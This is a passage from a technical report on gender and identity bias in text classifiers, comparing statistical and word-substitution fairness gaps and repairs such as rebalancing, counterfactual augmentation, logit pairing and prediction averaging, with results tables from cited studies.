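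Whatever the cause, the effect of reweighting on an ideal classifier does not depend on the second assumption. The weights for toxic and harmless comments about women are 1.085 and 0.991, and those for comments about men are 0.900 and 1.014. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of "toxic" rise by log(1.085/0.991) = 0.09 for every comment about women and fall by 0.12 for every comment about men. The log-odds for female wording minus those for male wording therefore increase by 0.21, even if that difference was already positive. The table shows an invented comment, which the classifier labels toxic if its log-odds are above zero.

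| Training | Log-odds with female wording | Log-odds with male wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.05 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| Reweighted | +0.04 | −0.27 | +0.31 |

The classifier flags neither version of the comment after ordinary training, but after reweighting it flags only the version about a woman, so the comment adds to the causal gap.

The statistical gap moves in the same direction for the same reason. Because it starts negative, an upward push for comments about women brings it closer to zero, while the same push moves the causal gap, which starts positive, further from zero. Real classifiers will follow this arithmetic only roughly, partly because some comments mention both women and men, and their identity words do not show clearly which group the annotators assigned.

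If the explanation is right, a developer can predict the effect of rebalancing from figures available beforehand. Rebalancing should reduce the causal gap when λ(female) − λ(male) has the same sign as that gap, at least until the correction overshoots, and increase it when the signs differ. The explanation also implies that rebalancing could open a statistical gap in some occupations. In the bag-of-words classifier, female wording lowered the recognition of architects by 3 points, but the rest of the women's biographies offset this. If rebalancing removed the effect of the wording and nothing else changed, the statistical gap for architects would grow from 0.2 to about 3 points in women's favour, even if the average gap across all occupations fell.

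Augmentation instead pairs each text with a copy in which the gendered words are swapped. Among texts with the same content and label, exactly half have female wording, so the identity words add no information about the label, even when the rest of the content is related to gender. This would explain why augmentation reduced the causal gap in both tasks.

### Treating "gay" and "straight" alike

Garg and colleagues compared the three causal repairs on toxic comment detection. They trained a neural network on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia and measured the gaps on a private set of comments from another forum, where identity words were more frequent. Their 50 identity terms included words for sexual orientation, race and religion. They used 35 of these in training and held back the other 15.

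The substitution gap in the table is the average absolute change in score when one identity word replaces another in a short harmless comment. The other two columns are statistical gaps, averaged over all pairs of identity words. The true negative rate is the share of harmless comments that the classifier lets through. All gaps are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.082 means 8.2 percentage points.

| Training | Substitution gap | True negative gap | True positive gap |
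|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

With λ = 5, logit pairing nearly eliminated the substitution gap and halved the true negative gap, but the true positive gap grew from 0.082 to 0.112. Blindness had almost the same effect. The ordinary model had wrongly flagged many harmless comments because they contained a word such as "gay", and this stopped once the word no longer raised the score. But some toxic comments had crossed the threshold only because of such a word, so the retrained classifiers missed more toxic comments overall. The wider true positive gap implies that this increase in misses was uneven across groups. Some of the missed comments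 change meaning when the identity word changes, which is a problem for the substitution test itself.

A weak penalty avoided this trade-off. With λ = 0.05, the substitution gap fell by half and both statistical gaps narrowed slightly. A developer who accepts a causal gap above zero may therefore not have to widen a statistical one.

Augmentation was much less effective here than in Chen and colleagues' experiments. It reduced the score of "Some people are gay" only from 0.98 to 0.82, and on a separate set of harmless template sentences, the substitution gap increased from 0.180 to 0.226. The results may differ between the studies because a few swapped copies cover only a small part of the possible combinations when there are dozens of identity words, whereas two genders need just one copy per text. The studies also used different models and measures.

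All three repairs worked mainly for the words on the training list. On the words Garg and colleagues held back, the substitution gap was 0.091 after ordinary training, 0.090 with blindness and 0.076 with the strongest logit pairing. The blind classifier scored both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61, but it scored "Some people are Christian" at 0.16 because "Christian" was not on the list.

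A study of Dutch hate speech appears to show the reverse of Chen and colleagues' result for biographies, since augmentation narrowed the statistical gaps but widened part of the causal one. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) trained a Dutch version of BERT on posts in which they had replaced group names such as "Moroccan" with others. Their most successful method kept a replacement only if a language model assigned the new sentence at least as high a probability as the original. It reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.38 to 0.06 and the equalized odds gap from 0.53 to 0.11. They measured the substitution gap on short phrases, such as "hug" or "destroy" followed by a group name. That gap fell from 0.36 to 0.001 for harmless phrases but rose from 0.11 to 0.20 for toxic ones.

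Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic replacements added noise to the training data. A simpler possibility is that the classifier became less inclined to call anything hateful. It recognised 81% of offensive posts, down from 91%, and 83% of acceptable posts, up from 72%. A classifier that calls nearly every phrase toxic will have a small substitution gap on toxic phrases and a larger one on harmless phrases, and a more lenient classifier will have the opposite pattern. The fall in the statistical gaps may also be weak evidence about ordinary posts. If Bauer and colleagues calculated those gaps on the same phrases, every group appeared in identical contexts, so the gaps could not include the composition differences that augmentation leaves in place.

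## Can one classifier have small gaps on both tests?

Chen and colleagues combined rebalancing with counterfactual data augmentation to see whether one classifier could do well on both tests. The causal gap almost disappeared, but the statistical gap only shrank.

### Balanced data with swapped copies

Augmentation leaves proxy words linked to the label, and rebalancing weakens that link, so the two repairs could complement each other.

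For the biographies, Chen and colleagues resampled first and then added a swapped copy of each biography in the new training set. When they reweighted instead, they gave each copy the same weight as its original. The male paralegal's biography in the earlier example had a weight of 3.93, so its copy with "she" would also have a weight of 3.93. The table gives BERT's overall gaps in true positive rates, in percentage points, over three training runs.

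| Training | Accuracy | Statistical gap | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 7.47 ± 0.90 | 1.46 ± 0.27 |
| Oversampling and augmentation | 95.67% | 5.49 ± 0.33 | 0.12 ± 0.03 |
| Undersampling and augmentation | 95.09% | 4.67 ± 0.27 | 0.13 ± 0.01 |
| Reweighting and augmentation | 95.78% | 4.60 ± 0.19 | 0.15 ± 0.02 |

Reweighting with augmentation removed 90% of the causal gap and 38% of the statistical gap without reducing accuracy. Almost all of the statistical improvement came from reweighting, which alone lowered that gap to 4.63 points. Adding augmentation then cut the causal gap from 0.38 to 0.15. ALBERT showed the same pattern, with a statistical gap of 4.30 and a causal gap of 0.14 after both methods were applied.

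The remaining statistical gap is about 30 times the causal gap. Noise from small groups in the test set does not explain most of it, since subtracting the 1.8 points estimated earlier would still leave about 4.2 points.

### The order of the steps and the weight of the copies

This recipe worked less well on the toxic comments. Chen and colleagues suspect that comments mentioning both women and men are the reason, because swapping the gendered words can reverse which gender these comments seem to be about. They therefore made the copies first, then resampled the originals and the copies separately, using each copy's new gender. For reweighting, they gave every copy a weight of 1.

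| Training | Statistical gap, positive predictions | Causal gap, positive predictions | Statistical gap, true positives | Causal gap, true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.79 | +0.89 | −2.77 | +2.33 |
| Oversampling and augmentation | −2.09 | +0.18 | −1.11 | +0.39 |
| Undersampling and augmentation | −1.90 | +0.11 | −1.66 | +0.14 |
| Reweighting and augmentation | −1.76 | +0.33 | +0.56 | +1.08 |

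Rebalancing alone had widened the causal gaps on these comments, and adding the copies reversed that. The statistical gap in positive predictions is still about two points, but a classifier that reproduced the annotators' labels would have a gap of −2.1, and all three combined classifiers are within 0.4 points of that. The gap in true positive rates would be a better guide, but for the combined methods it varied by one to two points between training runs. For harmless comments, where the estimates are steadier, undersampling with augmentation cut the statistical gap from 1.28 to 0.57 points.

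Chen and colleagues also compared several variants on BERT. The gaps here are for positive predictions.

| Variant | Statistical gap | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|
| Oversample, then make copies | −2.73 ± 0.72 | 0.01 ± 0.09 |
| Make copies, then oversample | −2.09 ± 0.30 | 0.18 ± 0.16 |
| Undersample, then make copies | −2.12 ± 0.51 | 0.12 ± 0.11 |
| Make copies, then undersample | −1.90 ± 0.19 | 0.11 ± 0.11 |
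| Reweight, copy has its original's weight | −2.30 ± 0.35 | 0.16 ± 0.11 |
| Reweight, copy has the weight for its new gender | −1.82 ± 0.36 | 0.65 ± 0.24 |
| Reweight, every copy has a weight of 1 | −1.76 ± 0.36 | 0.33 ± 0.11 |

Every text in the training set has its partner if the copies are added last. Resampling after adding them leaves some texts without a partner, which may be why the causal gap was larger when oversampling came second. With undersampling, the order made no difference to the causal gap.

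The effect of the weights follows from the arithmetic in the previous section. If a copy takes the weight for its new gender, a toxic comment counts for 1.085 in female wording and 0.900 in male wording, although the rest of the comment is the same. An ideal classifier would then learn that female words add 0.21 to the log-odds of "toxic". If the copy shares its original's weight, the two versions count equally and the female words add nothing. If every copy has a weight of 1, they add 0.09 to 0.12. The measured causal gaps for the three weightings follow the same order.

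Chen and colleagues preferred the weight of 1 because it gave the smallest statistical gap and a fairly small causal gap. But if the target is −2.1 instead of zero, sharing the original's weight does about as well on the statistical test and has half the causal gap.

### Averaging over both versions of a text

A developer can also remove the causal gap without retraining. Matton and colleagues leave the classifier as it is and change how they use it:

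1. An editor, in their case a language model, writes a version of the text for each value of the protected attribute.
2. The classifier gives each version a probability.
3. The final prediction is a weighted average of these probabilities.

The nurse's sentence from the start of this report scored 0.81 with "she" and 0.74 with "he". With equal weights, the prediction is 0.775 for either version, because both lead to the same pair of edited texts. Any other fixed weights would also give both versions the same prediction. Giving more weight to the version received would make the prediction depend on gender again.

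The guarantee depends on the editor, which must change every sign of gender on its list, leave everything else alone, and produce the same pair of texts whichever version it starts from. Matton and colleagues discarded rewrites that failed their checks, and their paralegal test set contains only biographies that the editor could put into male, female and neutral wording. Results might be worse on texts that are harder to rewrite.

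Fixed weights also distort the probabilities. In the main experiment, 95% of the paralegals in the training data were women and 95% of the attorneys were men. The formula for λ(s) then gives these chances that someone is a paralegal:

| Chance based on the rest of the text | Female version | Male version | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.3% | 25% |
| 20% | 83% | 1.3% | 42% |
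| 80% | 98.7% | 17% | 58% |

The averages are in the right order but too close to 50%. Matton and colleagues prove that fixed weights always preserve the order under their assumptions. To recover the correct probability, we must weight each version by the chance of that gender given the rest of the text. In the 20% row, these weights are 0.23 for the female version and 0.77 for the male one, which gives an average of 20%. Since the weights depend on the training data, Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability the language model assigns to the text of each version. They use equal weights instead if checks on unlabeled texts suggest the estimates are unreliable.

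They tested the method on six language models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, using 291 biographies of attorneys and 291 of paralegals. The table shows the chance that a random paralegal scores higher than a random attorney after training on the labels alone, averaged over the six models.

| Prediction | Link between gender and occupation reversed | No link | Same link as in training |
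|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 37.8% | 79.3% | 99.2% |
| Equal-weight average | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Model trained on balanced data | 94.5% | 95.0% | 95.6% |

When the link was reversed, averaging raised accuracy from 38.6% to 86.8%. The gain was much smaller for models with no extra training on biographies, whose ranking score rose from 76.2% to 79.2%.

Matton and colleagues did not measure a statistical gap. Their reversed test set could not have shown the gap on unaltered biographies, because at least 228 of the 291 biographies in each occupation had a swapped gender. In theory, averaging removes the causal gap and leaves the composition difference. It would give the invented surgeon classifier, whose statistical gap was zero, a statistical gap of about 8 points in favour of women.

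Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, measured statistical gaps after averaging, though on tables of personal data rather than text. They prove that averaging achieves demographic parity if the other features are unrelated to the protected attribute, which is seldom true of real features. Across three data sets and three types of model, the gap in positive predictions fell by at most 38%.

They also present a theorem that, after averaging, the equalized-odds gap is at most half the average change caused by flipping the attribute. This cannot be true in general, because the surgeon classifier that ignored pronouns is a counterexample. Flipping the gender doesn't change its output, so the theorem would limit its gap to zero, but its true positive gap is 8 points.

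### Recent text classifiers tested for both gaps

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues tested a range of repairs on comments from Civil Comments and reported both kinds of gap. Their substitution gap is the average absolute change in the predicted label's probability when words for one group replace words for another. The table gives some of their BERT results as absolute values in percentage points. The false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that the classifier misses, so a gap in it is the same size as the gap in true positive rates.

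| Groups and training | False positive gap | False negative gap | Substitution gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white, ordinary | 0.50 | 10.04 | 3.17 |
| Black and white, augmentation | 5.88 | 18.45 | 0.50 |
| Black and white, dropout | 0.78 | 10.82 | 3.43 |
| Women and men, ordinary | 0.03 | 11.98 | 0.66 |
| Women and men, augmentation | 2.00 | 7.57 | 0.50 |
| Women and men, dropout | 1.46 | 3.50 | 0.52 |

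For race, augmentation removed most of the substitution gap but nearly doubled the false negative gap. Both error gaps for race also widened in the other three classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained with augmentation. For gender, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, gave the best result. It narrowed the false negative and substitution gaps and slightly raised accuracy, but widened the false positive gap. Dropout narrowed neither gap for race, so it is not a reliable fix.

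Wang and colleagues also penalised classifiers during training for relying on identity words. One version of the penalty hides those words and penalises the resulting change in the classifier's probability. The penalty reduced the false negative gap for race, gender and religion, and the substitution gap for race. But they chose the penalty's strength separately for each measure, so the low figures may belong to different classifiers and do not show that any single classifier had small gaps on every measure. Choosing such a classifier in advance may also be hard, because a model's group gaps on validation data predicted its rank on the test data no better than chance.

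An earlier system combined the same two repairs as Chen and colleagues. In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) placed a small model on top of three existing safety classifiers. They trained it on texts paired with copies rewritten for other groups, and drew more examples from the groups on which it had performed worst. The variation in hate scores between copies of the same text fell by 66%. However, they also balanced the test texts with copies, so their group averages leave out most of the composition difference.

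### What the classifier would have to ignore

A classifier can have small gaps on both tests. For example, a perfect occupation classifier would identify every nurse in either wording, so both of its true positive gaps would be zero.

An imperfect classifier with no causal gap can also have no statistical gap, but only if it recognises women and men in the same occupation equally often from the rest of their biographies. It can do this by ignoring every proxy word that is more common for one gender in that occupation, or by responding to different proxy words in ways that cancel out. For example, mentions of a fellowship gave the female surgeons 8 points, and a phrase more common in men's biographies could give the male surgeons 8 points. The statistical gap might return in a new set of biographies where either phrase was more or less common.

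Jung and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring a proxy under controlled conditions. They altered small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, using visual noise to represent the protected attribute and contrast to represent the proxy. They then trained classifiers to imitate four "teacher" models that differed in how much they relied on contrast. When the teacher relied most on contrast, changing the contrast altered 18.1% of the classifier's predictions, and its equalized-odds disparity was 12.65 points. When the teacher relied least on contrast, the figures were 4.7% and 4.01 points. The counterfactual disparity stayed between 2.3% and 3.6% throughout, so a test that changed only the protected attribute would hardly have distinguished the classifiers.

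How much accuracy a classifier loses by ignoring a proxy word depends on how well the word predicts the true label. "Husband" is a weak predictor of whether someone is a surgeon, but a fellowship may be a strong one. Suppose that half the doctors in a data set are surgeons, and that 70% of surgeons and 30% of the other doctors mention a fellowship. A classifier that used only whether a doctor mentions a fellowship would be right 70% of the time. Without that information, it could only guess and would be right half the time.

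Even ignoring the identity words reduces performance if gender predicts the label. In Matton and colleagues' experiment, averaging lowered the ranking score from 99.2% to 94.5% when the link between gender and occupation was the same as in training. The lost information was useful only while that link held. When the link was reversed, the unchanged model scored 37.8%.

Chen and colleagues' reweighted and augmented classifier lost no accuracy but still had a statistical gap of 4.60 points, and they did not measure how much accuracy it would lose if the remaining gap were closed. Jung and colleagues' imitation method lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points on the celebrity photographs.

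## When does the word-substitution test give a wrong answer?

The word-substitution test can raise a false alarm by finding a gap in a classifier that is working properly, or miss a bias by finding no gap in a classifier that responds to a person's group. Most false alarms come from swaps that change more than the group. The test usually misses a bias because the swap leaves some signs of the group in place, or because opposite effects cancel out in the average.

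### Swaps that change the correct label

People on internet forums often use "gay" as an insult but rarely use "straight" as one. "That's so gay" may therefore be toxic even though "That's so straight" is harmless. Suppose a classifier scores the two comments 0.85 and 0.10 for toxicity. The substitution test gives a gap of 0.75, although the classifier is right both times. Garg and colleagues call such a pair an asymmetric counterfactual. A classifier that had to score both comments alike would either let the insult through or flag the harmless remark.

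They also checked how often this matters in practice. After they retrained their toxicity model with the strongest logit pairing, which penalises differences between the model's outputs for a comment and its swapped copies, it missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these (33%) had an identity-word swap that should change the label. The retrained model also caught 20 toxic comments that the ordinary model had missed, and none of those had such a swap. The ordinary model may therefore have been right to respond to the identity word in about a third of the lost comments, but this doesn't explain the other 56.

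Garg and colleagues expected fewer asymmetric pairs, in which the swap should change the label, among harmless comments than among toxic ones. Suppose a list has 35 identity words and a certain phrase is insulting with only one of them. A toxic comment containing that word should become harmless under all 34 possible swaps, while a harmless comment containing any other word should become toxic under only one. They therefore concentrated on harmless comments, where the ordinary model's gap was 0.140, compared with 0.241 for toxic ones. Some of the gap for toxic comments may be legitimate. Harmless comments can also produce asymmetric pairs, such as when a swap turns "black power" into "white power".

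Applying the penalty only to harmless comments during training still reduced the gap on toxic comments from 0.241 to 0.029. The model had learned to represent all the identity words in nearly the same way, so it could no longer treat "gay" differently in toxic comments where the difference mattered.

In medicine, a patient's sex can change the correct answer. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, left 22 case descriptions out of its gender swaps because they involved pregnancy or sex-specific conditions such as prostate and ovarian complaints. "She is 30 weeks pregnant and has a severe headache" has no sensible male version, and a model that gave the swapped version a different urgency rating would not be showing bias.

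### Swaps that produce unlikely texts

Some swaps produce sentences that hardly anyone would write. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) gives the example "The statue of Christ is magnificent in the church". Replacing only "Christ" with "Vishnu" puts a statue of a Hindu god in a church. If a sentiment classifier gives the new sentence a lower score, it may be responding to the odd combination rather than to Hinduism. Replacing "church" with "temple" as well would avoid the problem.

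Even a natural-sounding swap can change a prediction just because the wording is different. Yang and colleagues tested this with 919 medical exam questions that described a patient. Swapping the patient's gender changed the language model DeepSeek-R1's answer to 14.9% of the questions. Paraphrasing one sentence while keeping the gender the same changed its answer to 14.1%. An auditor who tried only the gender swap might have attributed all the changed answers to gender.

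A fair comparison needs a paraphrase that changes about as many words as the swap does, because heavier paraphrasing can change more answers. When Yang and colleagues asked a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text altered 6% of the answers, and those that changed 60% altered 14%.

The nurse's sentence from the start of this report shows how to match the two:

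- Original: "She runs a surgical ward, and her colleagues often ask her for advice."
- Gender swap: "He runs a surgical ward, and his colleagues often ask him for advice."
- Matched paraphrase: "She leads a surgical ward, and her coworkers frequently ask her for advice."

Each edit changes three of the 13 words. If the swap lowers the score for "nurse" by 0.07 and paraphrases typically move it by 0.06 in either direction, this sentence is weak evidence that the classifier responds to gender.

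Yang and colleagues used matched paraphrases to re-examine an earlier study in which language models had seemed sensitive to gender when giving medical advice. Neither swapping nor removing the gender words had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing. But the data set had only 100 case descriptions, so the comparison could have missed a small effect. A paraphrase can also change the meaning slightly, which makes a real effect of gender harder to detect. The method does find large effects. For example, when the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did.

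*EQUITRIAGE* includes another control, which replaces a patient's name with one from the same gender and racial group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". If the model's answer changes, the patient's gender cannot be the reason. The audit also measures how much answers vary when the text stays the same, because language models can give different answers to the same input even on settings meant to prevent this.

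### Words and names that are not on the list

A classifier can pass the test on every word an auditor tries and fail on others. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, for example, blindness removed the gap for the identity words used in training but hardly changed it for the words held back (0.090, compared with 0.091 for the ordinary model). An auditor who tested only the training words would have found no gap. Auditors should therefore include identity words that the developer did not use in training.

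First names cause a similar problem. Chen and colleagues' swap list contains none, so the test would change "Nancy joined the ward in 2009, and she now trains new staff" to "Nancy joined the ward in 2009, and he now trains new staff". Suppose that, compared with male equivalents, "she" raises the score for "nurse" by 0.02 and "Nancy" raises it by 0.06. The test would measure a gap of 0.02, a quarter of the combined effect. The edited sentence also pairs a typically female name with "he", which is unusual.

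An auditor can measure the effect of names separately from the effect of gender words. The main swap in *EQUITRIAGE* changes both the patient's first name and the gender words, and a second version changes only the gender words. If the first swap changed an average score by 8 points and the second by 2, names would account for roughly 6 points, assuming the two effects add up.

If the word list is too long, the substitutions start to change the content of the text. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross et al., 2022) includes names but leaves out words such as "surgeon" and "pink", which are only statistically or stereotypically associated with a gender. Lohia's method also replaces words that strongly influence the classifier with their opposites, so "He is a polite white man" can become "She is a rude black woman". A sentiment classifier should respond to the change from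 "polite" to "rude", so a difference in its scores for this pair would not be evidence of bias.

### Texts about several people

A swap can reverse who does what to whom. For example, swapping every gendered word in the invented comment "She left him because he is an idiot" gives "He left her because she is an idiot", so the target of the insult is now a woman.

Suppose a toxicity classifier scores this insult 0.70 when aimed at a man and 0.80 when aimed at a woman, and the annotators decided that the original comment was mainly about a woman. The test then treats the original (0.70) as the female version and the edited copy (0.80) as the male one, and calculates a causal gap of 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10. The classifier appears to flag comments about men more readily, although it is actually more sensitive to insults aimed at women.

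Some comments in Chen and colleagues' data mention both women and men, which can cause errors in the word-substitution test. Keeping only comments that annotators linked mainly to one gender should make these errors less common, but it does not show which person an insult is aimed at.

One solution is to change the words for only one person at a time, which Qian and colleagues trained a model to do. The user picks a word and a new group, and the model changes the other words that refer to the same person. In a passage about Queen Victoria and her mother, it changed "Queen Victoria" to "King Victor" and "her mother" to "his mother", but the mother remained a woman.

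Another solution is to try different combinations of swaps. Lohia gives the example "She is going to church, a white guy will be there too". It has four identity words, "she", "church", "white" and "guy", so with one alternative for each there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 edited versions. Lohia treats the clauses as independent and changes words in only one at a time, which leaves six versions. This saves effort, but it would miss a classifier that responded only to a combination requiring changes in both clauses, such as "He is going to church, a black guy will be there too".

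### Opposite effects that cancel out

A test can use good edits and still miss a bias because of how it averages the results. Suppose an auditor changes "he" to "she" in 1,000 biographies of surgeons, half researchers and half practitioners. The table gives the average change in the score for "surgeon", in percentage points, for three invented classifiers.

| Classifier | Researchers | Practitioners | Signed gap | Absolute gap |
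|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours female researchers and male practitioners | +10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Changes by 2 points at random after any edit | +2 or −2 | +2 or −2 | about 0 | 2 |
| Slightly favours women everywhere | +2 | +2 | +2 | 2 |

The signed gap is zero for the first classifier, even though it treats every surgeon differently depending on gender. The absolute gap detects this, but it cannot distinguish the second classifier, which has no gender bias, from the third, which is biased. An auditor needs both measures, plus the absolute gap for paraphrases, which shows how much of the change is noise.

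Calculating signed gaps for smaller groups of texts also helps. Chen and colleagues calculate a separate gap for each occupation, but opposite effects within surgery would still cancel, as they do for the first classifier in the table.

The signed gap is better at detecting a bias that is small but consistent. Yang and colleagues found a shift of about 0.5 in the log-odds of "professor". This shift was small compared with the variation between biographies, which had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, but it was easy to detect across 4,472 biographies because its direction was consistent.

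### Word lists, templates and language models

Auditors can create counterfactual texts in three main ways: swapping words from a list, filling in template sentences, or having a language model rewrite each text.

A word list takes no account of context, so the test can change words that have nothing to do with the group being tested. A list that includes "black" and "white" as racial terms could also change "He wore a black suit to the interview" to "He wore a white suit to the interview". Some earlier systems left these words out for this reason, so they could not test for racial bias expressed in those terms. Word lists are still used, though. They take little effort to apply, and anyone can repeat the test exactly. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) swapped words from a list of 192 gendered pairs in student essays to see whether language models would give different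 feedback.

Word substitution can produce many faulty sentences. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), human evaluators checked a random sample of 100 edited sentences for grammar, factual accuracy and whether the edit suited the context. With basic word swaps, fewer than half of the sentences were correct, and only 40% were for gender. When a language model helped choose the words and check the results, more than 70% were correct. These rates may overstate the problem for a fairness test, which does not always need factually accurate sentences. A false statement about a queen's gender may not matter to a sentiment classifier, though it would matter to one that detects misinformation.

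Qian and colleagues compared their trained rewriter with two rule-based tools. They measured how closely each tool's output matched edits written by people, using BLEU, which scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 100. The middle column shows how each tool rewrote "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek" when the target was a man.

| Tool | Edited text | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Trained rewriter | "He bent over to kiss his friends cheek" | 86.7 |
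| AugLy (rules) | "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek" | 80.6 |
| TextFlint (rules) | No change | 72.3 |

Even poor edits get high BLEU scores here, because most words should stay the same. The rewriter also made mistakes, such as producing 'A "Asian Austin Powers?"' when asked to change "black" to "Asian". The human editor also corrected "A" to "An".

Templates avoid most grammatical errors, and an auditor can choose sentences whose correct label is the same for every group. However, templates often name a group where ordinary writing would not. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*. They trained a range of language models to classify text as positive, neutral or negative, then inserted words for six racial groups into templates such as "A {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons".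 On one set of templates, most of the models mislabelled positive and neutral sentences as negative significantly more often than average when the group was white.

Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are prejudiced against white people. American writers tend to mention a person's race only when the person is not white, so the phrase "white cartoonist" is rarer in text than the number of white cartoonists would suggest. The models may be responding to this rarity, though the researchers say this hypothesis needs further study. If it is correct, the template test can wrongly indicate bias against one group and distort comparisons between that group and all the others.

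Language models can change names, pronouns and related words together, but they may also change things they should have left alone. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), a finance study, used a language model to rewrite the tone of executives' remarks and warns that such models can insert invented figures or false statements. It used a second copy of the same model to check for these errors and kept only the rewrites that got the top rating. However, the second copy may miss the kinds of mistakes that the first one makes.

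Matton and colleagues used a stricter procedure for their biographies of attorneys and paralegals:

1. Claude Opus rewrote the biography, or declared that the edit was not feasible.
2. A different model, Claude Sonnet, judged the rewrite.
3. If the rewrite failed, Opus had one chance to correct it.
4. Software checked that the text had changed, that its gender words matched the target, that it did not reveal the occupation and that its length was similar.
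5. The researchers discarded any rewrite that still failed.

The length check is loose. It accepts rewrites from 0.75 to 1.30 times the original word count, so a 72-word biography could shrink to 54 words or grow to 93. Detecting unwanted changes therefore depends mainly on the second model. Models and software did all the checking, so the procedure gives no human estimate of how many accepted rewrites are valid. Because difficult texts were discarded, the measured gap applies only to biographies that are easy to rewrite.

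On this evidence, language-model edits are the better choice for varied texts if people check a sample of the edits. A short list of pronouns is still reasonable for biographies that each describe one person, where few words are ambiguous, as long as nobody treats the result as the effect of every sign of gender.

### Can anyone change only a person's race?

A deeper objection is that the counterfactual behind the test makes no sense. Garg and colleagues cite a 2019 law review article by Issa Kohler-Hausmann that criticised counterfactual thinking about racial discrimination. In their summary, most social scientists regard race as socially constructed, so it may be unreasonable to try to change a person's race together with everything associated with it.

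An invented biography reads, "She is a Black surgeon who trained at a historically Black medical school and chairs a society for Black surgeons." Replacing only the first "Black" with "white" describes a very unusual career, while also changing the school and the society alters the surgeon's training and achievements. Neither version describes the same person with only her race changed, because her race has helped to shape the rest of her life. A similar argument applies to gender.

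Garg and colleagues reply that they change identity words in a text, not anyone's identity. The difference between a classifier's scores for the original biography and the edited copy is a fact about the classifier, and it doesn't depend on what race is. Similarly, if a toxicity model gives very different scores to "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight", we can see a problem without a theory of sexual orientation.

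The reply is a sound defence of the measurement, but it involves accepting that the test does not measure the effect of race or gender as such. Even the effect of the wording is not a single quantity. An auditor could change a patient's gender by replacing the pronouns or changing "male" to "female" in the description, and the two edits might have different effects. Yang and colleagues call each edit a "compound treatment" because it changes both the attribute and the wording. A result is more convincing if several ways of expressing the same change produce similar gaps.

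The word-substitution test can also miss unfairness that enters through information the swap doesn't change. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes a widely used American tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. The tool selected patients for extra care by predicting their future health costs. Black patients tended to spend less on care because they faced more barriers to getting it, so the tool underestimated how ill they were. Of the patients it selected, 17.7% were Black, and correcting the bias would have raised this to 46.5%. Changing a word for race in a patient's notes would not have revealed this problem, because the patient's costs would have stayed the same.

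Editing words doesn't avoid the social facts behind the objection either. "Gay" and "straight" are not interchangeable in "That's so gay", because people have used "gay" as an insult. "White cartoonist" sounds unusual because writers seldom mention that someone is white. An auditor has to know how people use the words to decide which swaps are fair comparisons.

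## Do large language models used as classifiers show the same split?

A general language model can classify a text without being trained for the task. The user gives it a prompt, such as a biography followed by a list of 28 occupations and a request to pick one. Most of the repairs described so far are unavailable because the user has no labelled training set to rebalance or add swapped copies to. The user also cannot predict the effect of "she" from counts of women and men in the training data, because the model learned its associations from huge amounts of general text.

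The user can still change the input. Averaging predictions over swapped versions of a text works for any model that gives probabilities, and many employers already delete names from résumés before screening them. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested how well deletion hides a candidate's group, using 620 counterfactual résumés and nine open-weight models. The models recovered the group from the remaining prose at an overall rate of 0.757, and 1.000 when the cues were prominent. These rates do not measure bias, because a model that can identify a candidate's group does not necessarily use it when ranking candidates.

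Results also depend on how the user sets up the task. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on texts from Bias in Bios, giving it a choice between the right occupation and one similar alternative, such as nurse and physician. It was right 83.4% of the time. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) gave an instruction-trained model of the same size and family all 28 occupations to choose from, and it was right 47.1% of the time. A gap in true positive rates on one of these tasks would be a poor guide to the gap on the other.

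### Sixteen models and 30,000 biographies

Kher and colleagues tested 16 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They restricted the output to the 28 occupation names and always took the most likely answer, so random sampling played no part. Their statistical gap compares the occupations that a model predicts for women with those it predicts for men:

½ × Σ |share of women labelled y − share of men labelled y|, added up over all occupations y

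Suppose a model labels 15% of women and 5% of men as nurses, labels 5% of women and 15% of men as surgeons, and otherwise treats the groups alike. The gap is half the sum of the two 10-point differences, or 10 points. The table gives five of the results.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in predicted occupations |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 13.9% | 24.3 points |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28.7% | 13.3 points |
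| OLMo2-7B | 56.8% | 28.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% | 20.7 points |
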